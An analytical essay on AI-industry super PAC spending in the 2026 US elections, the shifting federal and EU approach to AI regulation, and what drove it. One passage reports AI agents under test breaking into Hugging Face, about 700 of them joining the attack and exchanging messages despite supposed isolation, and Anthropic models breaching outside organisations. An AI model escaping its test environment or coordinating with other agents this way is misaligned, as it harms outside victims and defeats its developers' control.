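Most published totals draw on the super PACs' own reports to the FEC, but they range from $27 million to $250 million because they cover different groups, dates and kinds of spending. The June figures come from the Los Angeles Times and from Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), which used OpenSecrets' count. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* relays a figure from TechCrunch, and NDTV Profit carried Bloomberg's count after the election. NHPR's *AI-generated political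 ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) cites another large figure, from the Wesleyan Media Project.

| Source | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | More than $37 million | Both networks, to 21 June |
| Michigan Public | $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs on congressional races, to June |
| UA.News | $27.38 million | Leading the Future, primaries only |
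| Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only |
| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats, whole cycle |
| NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | Leading the Future, whole cycle |
| NDTV Profit | More than $63 million | Public First, by its own account |
| White | $250 million | AI and crypto together |
| NHPR | At least $187 million | Advertisements made with AI, whoever paid for them |

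Most of these figures are consistent. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $27.38 million from Leading the Future, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First. By 26 October, according to HR NEWS, Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and Public First another $1.1 million, bringing their combined total to about $59 million. The $79 million count covers spending through election day and includes other AI groups. Crypto groups spent more than $176 million, according to CryptoPotato. Subtracting that from White's $250 million leaves roughly $74 million for AI, close to the $79 million count.

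NDTV Profit's sums of $54 million for Leading the Future and $63 million for Public First are higher than the figures above for congressional races through late October, which are about $35 million and $24 million. State races explain a little of the difference, since Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. Public First's own number may also include issue advertising and transfers to other groups, such as the $3 million it gave to a committee that supported Scott Wiener in California. The larger sums may be a fair measure of each network's total effort, but it would be a mistake to add them together and compare the result with the FEC-based $79 million.

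The Wesleyan figure instead measures spending on campaign advertisements that used AI-generated images or video, such as one that showed Democrats hiding in a Trojan horse. More than 90 per cent of that money supported Republicans. A candidate who paid for such an advertisement may have had no connection with the AI industry and no view on how to regulate it.

The largest AI total, $79 million, is modest by the standards of 2026. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election, over five times as much, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

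### The Bores primary

The largest AI spending went to the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat of Representative Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025 because of the RAISE Act. Its first advertisement against him was unusually direct about AI, claiming that his act would give power to "dysfunctional bureaucrats" and "crush innovation". It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto executive, were backing Bores. Popular Information found that claim inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people in the effective altruism movement, which Bankman-Fried once helped to fund.

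Bores was not close to the front of a crowded field at that point, and the attack gave him attention and an enemy to run against. Weigel (2025) judged within weeks, in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that the super PAC's attack on its first target had failed.

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him, by a count reported in HR NEWS, or about $15 million, according to Stan and NDTV Profit. A super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million supporting Micah Lasher, a state legislator whom Nadler and Governor Hochul also supported. Lasher won on 23 June. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, he had 39.1 per cent to Bores's 35.

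The side that spent more AI money lost. Adding Bloomberg's money makes the totals much closer, with about $18 million spent against Bores or for his main rival and $13 million to $15 million spent for him. We can't tell from either comparison what effect Leading the Future's money had. Without its attack, Bores would not have faced $8.2 million of hostile advertising, but he would also have been less well known, and Public First would have had less reason to spend so much on him, so he might have lost by more. Lasher's endorsements and Bloomberg's money could easily account for a four-point lead.

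The $8.2 million was also poor value in policy terms. WYSU (2026) reported that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety too, but the industry didn't attack him in the same way. He and Bores would probably vote the same way on most AI bills. The industry may still have gained something, because Bores had made AI his main subject and would have had more reason than most new members to work on it.

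### The primaries elsewhere

The networks spent less on other primaries, with mixed results. In Illinois, Think Big spent more than $1 million to help Jesse Jackson Jr. return to Congress, while Public First's Democratic committee spent about $1 million against him. He lost to Donna Miller. Leading the Future also spent about $1 million supporting Melissa Bean, another former member of Congress, who won her party's nomination.

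In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points to Aaron Flint, for whom American Mission had bought advertising. "I got crushed," Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times. He blamed the money, which may have hurt him, but Trump had also endorsed Flint, and a Trump endorsement can decide a Republican primary by itself. Leading the Future often supported candidates Trump had endorsed. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* describes its support for Trump-endorsed Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, two of whom were already frontrunners.

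### The November results

After the Bores race, both networks spent much less. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Public First began spending on the general election only a few days before his count. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

South Carolina was the main exception. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, but by October 2026 its Republican senator, Darline Graham, was at risk of losing. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that American Mission and Building the Future, a new committee linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her. White and NDTV Profit put the total nearer $4.1 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran on protecting children online.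 Graham lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham, from committees linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,428 for Flint from Leading the Future; over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
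| Florida, 25th district | Over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz from Leading the Future; about $857,000 for Scott Singer from Public First, both in the primaries | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans from Public First | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary from Public First | Marques lost |

A Democrat beat a Republican in every one of these races. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and were on course for about 258 House seats and at least 54 in the Senate. Public First and Leading the Future both did well when they backed Democrats and badly when they backed Republicans. The candidates' party explains these results much better than either network's policy on AI.

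The same caution applies to White's finding that crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. All nine losses were to Democrats, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine. Crypto groups also spent more than $64 million of the $74.7 million that went to losing sides on a single race, the one in Ohio that returned Brown to the Senate.

There is better evidence that AI itself had become unpopular. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* mentions exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. The second figure probably overstates AI's importance, because people asked about one issue tend to say it matters and because the question combined AI with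 data centres, which many voters blame for higher electricity bills. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan, but people who vote against a local data centre may have no opinion about safety audits for frontier models.

The losses also don't show that AI money harmed the candidates who received it. Building the Future began spending on Graham because she was already slipping. A group that spends on struggling candidates will back many losers, even if every advertisement gains them votes.

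### Why win rates mislead

After the election, NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed (85%) had won seats in Congress, with two races not yet called. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won. By win rate, Leading the Future looked much more effective.

But suppose 40 of its 48 candidates were in safe seats. About 40 wins would then have come without any spending, and the network would have only one win to show from the eight races in doubt. More exactly, the number of wins to expect without the money is the sum of each candidate's chance of winning without it:

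effect of the money = actual wins − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₄₈)

Suppose one network backed 40 candidates with a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight with a 25 per cent chance. Its expected number of wins would be 39.2 + 2, or 41.2. If Public First backed five candidates with a 98 per cent chance and 12 with a 45 per cent chance, its expected number would be 4.9 + 5.4, or 10.3. These chances are invented, but they show that both networks could have finished with the records they did without affecting any race.

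A network could also raise its win rate very cheaply by giving small sums to candidates in safe seats. If Leading the Future had supported 100 more candidates this way, about 139 of its 148 candidates would have won, or 94 per cent. White has found that crypto groups also tend to back likely winners. In 2024, 82 per cent of the candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, had at least a 75 per cent chance of winning before the vote.

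Counting dollars instead of seats removes some of this distortion. White's *Election results* reports that AI and crypto groups achieved their aim in primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 per cent, but that only 72 per cent of their money was on the winning side. The groups were more likely to lose the races where they spent more.

Leading the Future can fairly reply that a seat that is safe for a party isn't safe for every candidate in that party's primary, which often decides who represents the district. UA.News reports that the network concentrated on primaries because it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. A million dollars can make a large difference in a race that few people follow. To test whether the spending changed results, a researcher would need polls from before the advertisements, or a comparison with similar candidates who got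 no help, and would have to allow for Trump's endorsements.

A donor might also back a certain winner to gain access, since the new member will know who helped and the Kalla and Broockman experiment suggests that donors get meetings with more senior people. Still, the winners made no clear promises in return. Ben McAdams of Utah, on whom Leading the Future spent over $1 million, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, spoke of both American competitiveness and concerns about AI. Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation after the network had spent more than $2 million on him.

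### Whether the threat changed anything

It is hard to find politicians whom Leading the Future frightened into leaving AI alone. If it had done so, the points above would matter little. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking political risks on AI safety. Bores said much the same after his defeat. Their accounts of its aim are believable because the network resembles Fairshake.

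The best example comes from crypto. When Sherrod Brown ran again in 2026, he told The New York Times that crypto "has a part, a role, in our economy", which was milder than what he had said as a committee chairman. The industry had helped remove him from office two years earlier, so he had an obvious reason to soften his tone. But he softened it only so far, and also promised to take on the "crypto/data center crowd".

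No legislator appears to have said publicly that fear of Leading the Future made them drop an AI bill. That is weak evidence against deterrence, because few politicians would admit to it. Their actions are more informative. Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act in December 2025, a few weeks after the network named Bores as a target. Fear of its money may have added to the pressure from the companies' direct lobbying, but she still signed the law. Connecticut and Illinois then passed AI laws while the network was spending millions on primaries. Lasher campaigned on AI safety in the same race where Bores was under attack for it. Lori Trahan moved towards stricter federal rules in November, after the election.

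Most of these people had little to fear. By late October, Bores was the only candidate against whom Leading the Future had spent a large sum. A politician who weighs such a threat has to consider the chance of becoming a target as well as the damage:

expected cost = chance of being targeted × loss in the chance of winning

If an attack lowers a candidate's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, a bill's leading sponsor, with perhaps a 50 per cent chance of being attacked, faces an expected loss of 10 points. For a co-sponsor with a 1 per cent chance, the loss is 0.2 points, too small to notice. Lasher's experience fits this. If the threat works at all, it should discourage legislators from writing and leading AI bills much more than from voting for them. A shortage of ambitious legislators willing to lead a strong bill, especially among those who hoped to move up to Congress as Bores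 did, would therefore be better evidence of its effect than votes.

The election probably made lawmakers less afraid of super PAC spending. Brown won his seat back despite the $64 million spent against him, and White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than AI money. He works for a progressive group that favours regulation, but the exit poll gives his view some support. The Bores race could still worry a cautious legislator, because Bores lost despite at least $13 million of outside help, far more than most targets could expect.

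### What the donors and the networks concluded

Some of Leading the Future's donors pulled back before the election. OpenAI's president, Brockman, who had supplied much of the AI money in politics, abandoned his second $25 million contribution in September after the company's employees objected strongly to the network's part in the Bores race. In mid-October Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the network's funders, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

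Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but he was claiming a Democratic landslide as a victory for his cause. Seven of Public First's 17 candidates lost, and the group is funded largely by an AI company. Leading the Future pointed to the candidates it backed who won. It had just over $20 million left and intends to spend again in 2028.

Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the stronger argument that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." With 54 seats, Democrats would need six Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and a network with allies in both parties may be able to keep them from getting six. But Leading the Future would also need 60 votes for the law it wants Congress to pass, which would override state laws.

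## Whether new evidence about risk explains the turn

If governments had learned after 2023 that advanced AI was less dangerous than they had feared, they would have had a good reason to withdraw rules, however much companies were spending on politics. The order of events can rule out some explanations, since neither a study published in 2026 nor a super PAC that didn't yet exist can explain a decision made in 2025.

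| Period | Evidence about risk | Policy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Researchers and company leaders warn of catastrophe; few tests exist | Biden signs Executive Order 14110; Trump promises to cancel it | 458 organisations lobby on AI |
| 2024 | Early tests find little or no help for would-be bioterrorists | Republican platform promises repeal; California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | 648 organisations lobby on AI; Musk spends over $250 million on the election |
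| January–June 2025 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases a strong low-cost model | Trump revokes the order; the House passes the moratorium | Anthropic more than doubles its quarterly lobbying |
| July–December 2025 | OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological risk; Anthropic reports AI-run espionage | Senate rejects the moratorium; Action Plan; order against state laws | Leading the Future and Public First launch |
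| January–June 2026 | Trial finds no significant help for laboratory novices; Anthropic's Mythos finds serious software flaws | Colorado weakens its law; Trump creates voluntary model reviews, then restricts Anthropic's models | OpenAI and Anthropic spend $5.75 million on lobbying, over twice their total for 2024 |
| July–December 2026 | AI agents break into outside companies' systems | White House accord on safety controls; Democrats win Congress | Record lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia |

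The federal retreat from AI regulation was fastest in 2025. Much of the industry's lobbying and political spending came after the retreat had begun, and so did most of the evidence on either side about AI's risks.

### The case that the danger had shrunk

The 2023 warnings were mostly forecasts. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first tests were less alarming. In January 2024 RAND, a research institute, reported on teams that had planned imaginary biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI reported the same month that GPT-4 gave people at most a mild advantage in gathering information about biological threats.

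Politicians and advisers in both parties pointed to this lack of evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a letter to Governor Newsom in which Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. They also quote Jacob Helberg, who later joined Trump's State Department, calling action against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem".

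In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that pessimists had expected one model to improve itself and far surpass the others, but that the leading companies' models were performing about equally well. He had a point about that forecast, but a model can help a hacker without being better than its rivals, and close competition might make developers less careful.

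The best experimental evidence for the reassuring view came from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Some could use mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

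These percentages represent about four and five people. Even if language models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The group with language models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences weren't statistically significant. The trial is a good reason to doubt that the models of 2025 gave novices the skills of virologists. It isn't evidence about experts, later models or hacking. It appeared 13 months after Trump revoked Biden's order.

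### The case that it had grown

Developers' own assessments became more worrying from the middle of 2025. In July OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "High" rating for biological risk, the level at which a model might help a novice cause severe harm. The company had no definite evidence that the agent could do this and described the rating as a precaution. A developer that warns about its product is also advertising the product's power, which is a reason for some suspicion of such ratings. But a high rating obliges the company to pay for extra safeguards.

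In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail to check this. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, written by a large international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in their operations. It also noted that several developers had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

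Two months later Anthropic released Mythos to a small number of organisations. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* puts the number at roughly 50 and describes the model as good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Anthropic extended access to about 200 organisations in June. OpenAI announced its own cybersecurity system, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

When Trump signed his order against state AI laws, the evidence that AI helps novices do dangerous work in biology was still mixed, but the evidence that it helps hackers had become much stronger. Anthropic had published its espionage report four weeks earlier. An official who followed the evidence would have had more reason for caution than a year before, so the retreat doesn't fit either trend well.

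### What officials cited when they acted

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (January 2025) describes Trump as "fulfilling his promise" to revoke an order that imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Executive Order 14179, published as the White House's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), lists the aims of keeping America's lead and freeing AI from "ideological bias". The White House did not claim at the time that AI had turned out to be safer than expected, and neither document mentions a test, a study or an incident.

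Presidents seldom cite research in executive orders, so this omission is weak evidence on its own. An official might also have thought the rules burdensome because he privately judged the risk to be small. But a government acting on that judgement would probably have removed only the duties that concerned that risk. Trump cancelled the whole order at once. Besides the duty to report safety tests, the order had already led to a rule on discrimination by AI in health programmes (Defense One, 2024), and evidence about biological weapons has no bearing on that kind of discrimination.

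Officials also continued to acknowledge the danger. In the Action Plan of July 2025, they warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The administration has kept the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, but renamed it twice, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

Published research also can't by itself explain why governments moved in opposite directions, because they all had access to it. New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models while the White House was trying to stop such laws. Differences in party, ideology and local interests can explain that split.

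The lack of evidence did matter in one earlier decision, Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The narrower law he signed a year later required developers to disclose more, which is roughly what someone who wanted better evidence would require.

### A promise older than the donations

On 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel it and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one" (CNN, 2023). According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had used AI to censor political speech. He was speaking to an audience that cared about censorship, and a company that disliked reporting its training runs would be unlikely to have chosen that argument.

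The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform the following July, calling Biden's order "dangerous" and saying it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, who had just proposed the moratorium on state laws, called this an "unsurprising backlash" to a president who had tried to make AI policy alone. His explanation is plausible, since Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's other actions on the day he revoked the AI order.

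Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump that July, more than seven months after his promise in Iowa. In a podcast about their decision, Horowitz read out the platform's sentence on AI, said it "sounds like a good plan to me", and mentioned that they had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. Fortune (2024), which reported the podcast, also noted that Andreessen had criticised the computing threshold above which Biden's order required government scrutiny.

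The dinner is the best support for the view that donors shaped the revocation. It might have made a campaign line about free speech a firmer commitment, or influenced what replaced the order. Fortune doesn't date the dinner, but it could have led to the promise only if it took place before December 2023. Leading the Future can't have influenced the revocation, because the group was founded seven months later.

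Much of the industry doesn't seem to have expected a sharp break. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, told reporters in July 2024 that there was "a lot of similarity" between the Trump and Biden administrations' approaches to AI. Lobbyists have reasons to stay on good terms with both parties, but Cooper doesn't sound like someone whose industry had arranged the repeal.

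Ideology helps to explain which parts of AI policy angered Republicans most. Fortune (2025) observed that Trump's emphasis on "human flourishing" in January 2025 echoed his campaign and matched Elon Musk's complaints about "woke AI". In July 2025 Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* lists it among the administration's main acts on AI. Vance raised a different objection, the older theory of regulatory capture, when he told a Senate hearing in 2024 that premature regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents".

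None of this explains why a conservative would object to a developer telling the government how it protects its model weights. The most likely explanation is that Biden put that requirement in the same executive order as his policies on discrimination. A politician who wanted to get rid of those policies could revoke both at once and had no political reason to separate them.

Competition with China explains the later decisions better than it explains the first one. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, and American technology shares didn't fall sharply until a week later. That shock can't have caused the revocation, but it could have influenced the moratorium and the Action Plan. The argument about China was older, and Andreessen had warned in 2024 that America would "hamstring" itself "while China lights up on this". Yet by May 2026, Lau and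 colleagues report, the administration had approved sales of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, although none had shipped by then. Many officials probably did fear losing to China, but they applied that concern more consistently to safety rules than to chip sales.

### The same president changes course

The partial reversal of 2026 is a better test of whether new evidence explains policy changes than the retreat of 2025, because the same president and party remained in power. The main change that spring was in the technology. Mondaq's account of the June order credits Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber with "effectively reshaping" the administration's approach. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes the order as the administration's first to directly address the national security implications of advanced models.

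Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but he called it off hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks. Sacks had by then left his post as AI adviser and reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, also attributes the cancellation to Sacks's concerns. Trump cited the lead over China as his reason.

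He signed the new version in private on 2 June, with the review period cut from 90 days to 30. Both versions were voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing, so the pressure campaign can't explain why the scheme had no legal force.

This is the strongest known case of industry influence on a federal AI decision. It comes close to the kind of reversal that, with the probabilities used earlier, raised the chance that lobbying was decisive from 50 per cent to 86. But some of Trump's own officials had opposed the draft, and Mondaq describes the 30 days as a compromise between the factions. If their opposition raises the probability of a reversal without outside pressure from 0.1 to 0.3, the result is weaker:

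(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 67 per cent

We also don't know how large a part money played. Musk had helped pay for Trump's election and Zuckerberg's company lobbies heavily, but either man could probably have reached the president anyway because of the companies they run. Sacks had worked for Trump and shared his views, and none of the three needed a registered lobbyist or a super PAC to call the president.

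Within weeks the government went much further than the order. Besides imposing the export controls on Anthropic, it pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarising Politico's reporting, says that some people in an industry that had bet heavily on Trump now missed Biden's style of regulation. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the new system "opaque, almost vibes-based" and said it had almost stopped new releases.

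An industry that controlled federal AI policy would not have wanted this outcome. New evidence about risk explains the timing better, though Khan thought the government had overreacted to risks it should have foreseen. He said officials hadn't hired the experts they needed because they had dismissed those risks. In his view, the earlier retreat from regulation made the later intervention cruder.

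### The summer's incidents and the companies' appeals

The next incidents involved the companies' own systems. In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. These attacks were better evidence of danger than a forecast or a laboratory score because they had real victims and the developers hadn't intended them.

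Some of the companies then asked for rules. OpenAI, which had wanted voluntary testing in March 2025, called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that there be coordination on the speed of development. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

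The incidents may have changed the companies' minds, but their incentives had changed too. In 2025 the likely alternative to federal regulation was very little regulation. By September 2026 the alternative was a growing set of state laws and a government that could block a model without explanation. Paul Lekas, of a trade association representing some leading developers, told Politico in June that there was a "real need for a formal process". A company can want a national rule because it fears its own models, because it wants predictable treatment, or because it hopes Congress will override the states in return. OpenAI's call is consistent with all three motives.

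A change in public mood can't explain the retreat, because Americans became more worried about AI before Biden signed his order and stayed worried while Trump dismantled it. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 50 per cent in 2025.

AI did become more important to voters. In July 2024 Fortune reported that it was not yet a top concern for them, which left politicians free to ignore voters' unease. By November 2026 a majority in one exit poll called AI and data centres a major factor in their vote. WilmerHale describes candidates from both parties campaigning on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These worries, which are distinct from fear of rogue agents, made it riskier for a politician to be seen as the industry's friend.

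Members of Congress responded to the incidents with bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two of them. One, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. The other, by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency existed. After the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate incidents as they happen, according to Lau and colleagues. Neither bill had become law by early December.

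### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers: controls inside each company, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies promised to make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, a promise that closely matches what had gone wrong that summer.

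The accord is not a law, and companies choose their own auditors. The table compares it with Biden's order and with the June order, under which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the reviews should cover.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of models above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Six companies that signed |
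| What they do | Report on training, security of weights and red-team results | Give the government access up to 30 days before other partners | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee |
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who checks | Commerce Department | NSA and other agencies | Auditor hired by the company |

The accord covers more of a developer's daily work than Biden's order, because the order required reports but no outside audit. But a company could leave the accord without penalty. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They agreed only to "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

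Officials defend the voluntary approach on two grounds. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who co-chairs Trump's AI task force, argues that a fixed law would quickly become out of date. He and others also think that audits and reports to boards make securities law relevant. Investors could sue a company that told them its safety controls worked when it knew from an audit that they didn't. This gives the promises some force, but securities law protects shareholders, and the people most at risk from a rogue agent may not own shares.

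*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the divisions behind this policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, had worked privately to get some oversight, including the voluntary reviews that the government has used for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon were wary of anything that might slow development. The accord gave Bessent and Wiles audits while letting Sacks and Michael avoid legislation.

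### Rising spending and changing policy

AI companies' lobbying spending rose during both the retreat from regulation and its partial reversal, so the amount spent can't by itself explain why policy changed direction. Spending kept rising in 2026, but the White House restricted two leading developers' models that year, and several companies asked for rules.

But money may have held back a stronger response. If the pressure for regulation rises from 2 units to 6 while the industry's influence rises from 1 to 3, the net pressure for rules rises from 1 to 3. Policy would have been twice as strict without the industry's money, though an observer who saw only spending and policy might conclude that the money had failed. The real sizes are unknown, but the shorter review period and the accord's lack of legal force are the sort of results this would produce.

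Total spending is a poor measure of opposition to regulation, since much of the growth came from Anthropic. The incidents, the election and the rise of officials who favoured oversight came within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. The change in the spring came before the summer's incidents and the general election campaign, so evidence about hacking was probably its main cause. By September, any of these could have pushed Trump towards the accord.

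Better evidence may come from Congress. WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to use subpoenas to examine how the administration makes AI policy, including whether industry pressure affected its decisions on chip exports. Records of who called the White House on the night before 21 May, and what they asked for, would be more useful for judging the industry's influence than another quarter of lobbying reports.

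## Europe and the United Kingdom: a comparison without super PACs

AI companies lobby in Brussels and London as well as in Washington, but they have no super PACs there. Rules on political money differ across Europe. France bans company donations to parties, while Britain allows them but caps parties' campaign spending. No AI group is known to have spent money in a European election on the scale of Leading the Future's spending in the United States. The European Commission drafts EU laws, and its members don't run for their posts. If European governments still retreated from AI regulation, super PACs can't be necessary for such a retreat, though lobbying might be.

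### How the EU came to delay its own law

The AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that police use in investigations. Providers must manage the risks, test for accuracy and keep records. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026.

The first prominent call to loosen the AI Act came from Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister advising the Commission, who singled out the Act and the EU's data protection law in his September 2024 report on competitiveness. A month later the EU's national leaders asked for action on his report and on another by Enrico Letta, and in November they called for a "simplification revolution", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the Council's announcement of the final law. From February 2025 the Commission proposed ten "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws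 at once, which covered farming, chemicals and defence as well as AI. The AI Act was one target of a much wider programme, just as Biden's AI order was one of dozens of actions that Trump cancelled together.

Less than two weeks after Draghi's report, Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI". LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause on the AI Act. The next month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

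The Trump administration was attacking the EU's digital rules at the same time, though mostly those for online platforms. Trump told countries with such rules to "show respect to America and our amazing tech companies or consider the consequences" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had said in February that the company would ask for Trump's help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it.

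Kroet reported on 29 October 2025 that the Commission was not considering a pause, but on 19 November it proposed a delay (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). With the probabilities used earlier, a reversal like this would make it 86 per cent likely that lobbying was decisive.

But officials had another reason to change course. The technical standards that tell companies how to meet the high-risk duties were late, and Parliament gave this as the purpose of the delay in a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. If the late standards gave a 0.4 probability of a reversal without decisive lobbying, the result is much weaker:

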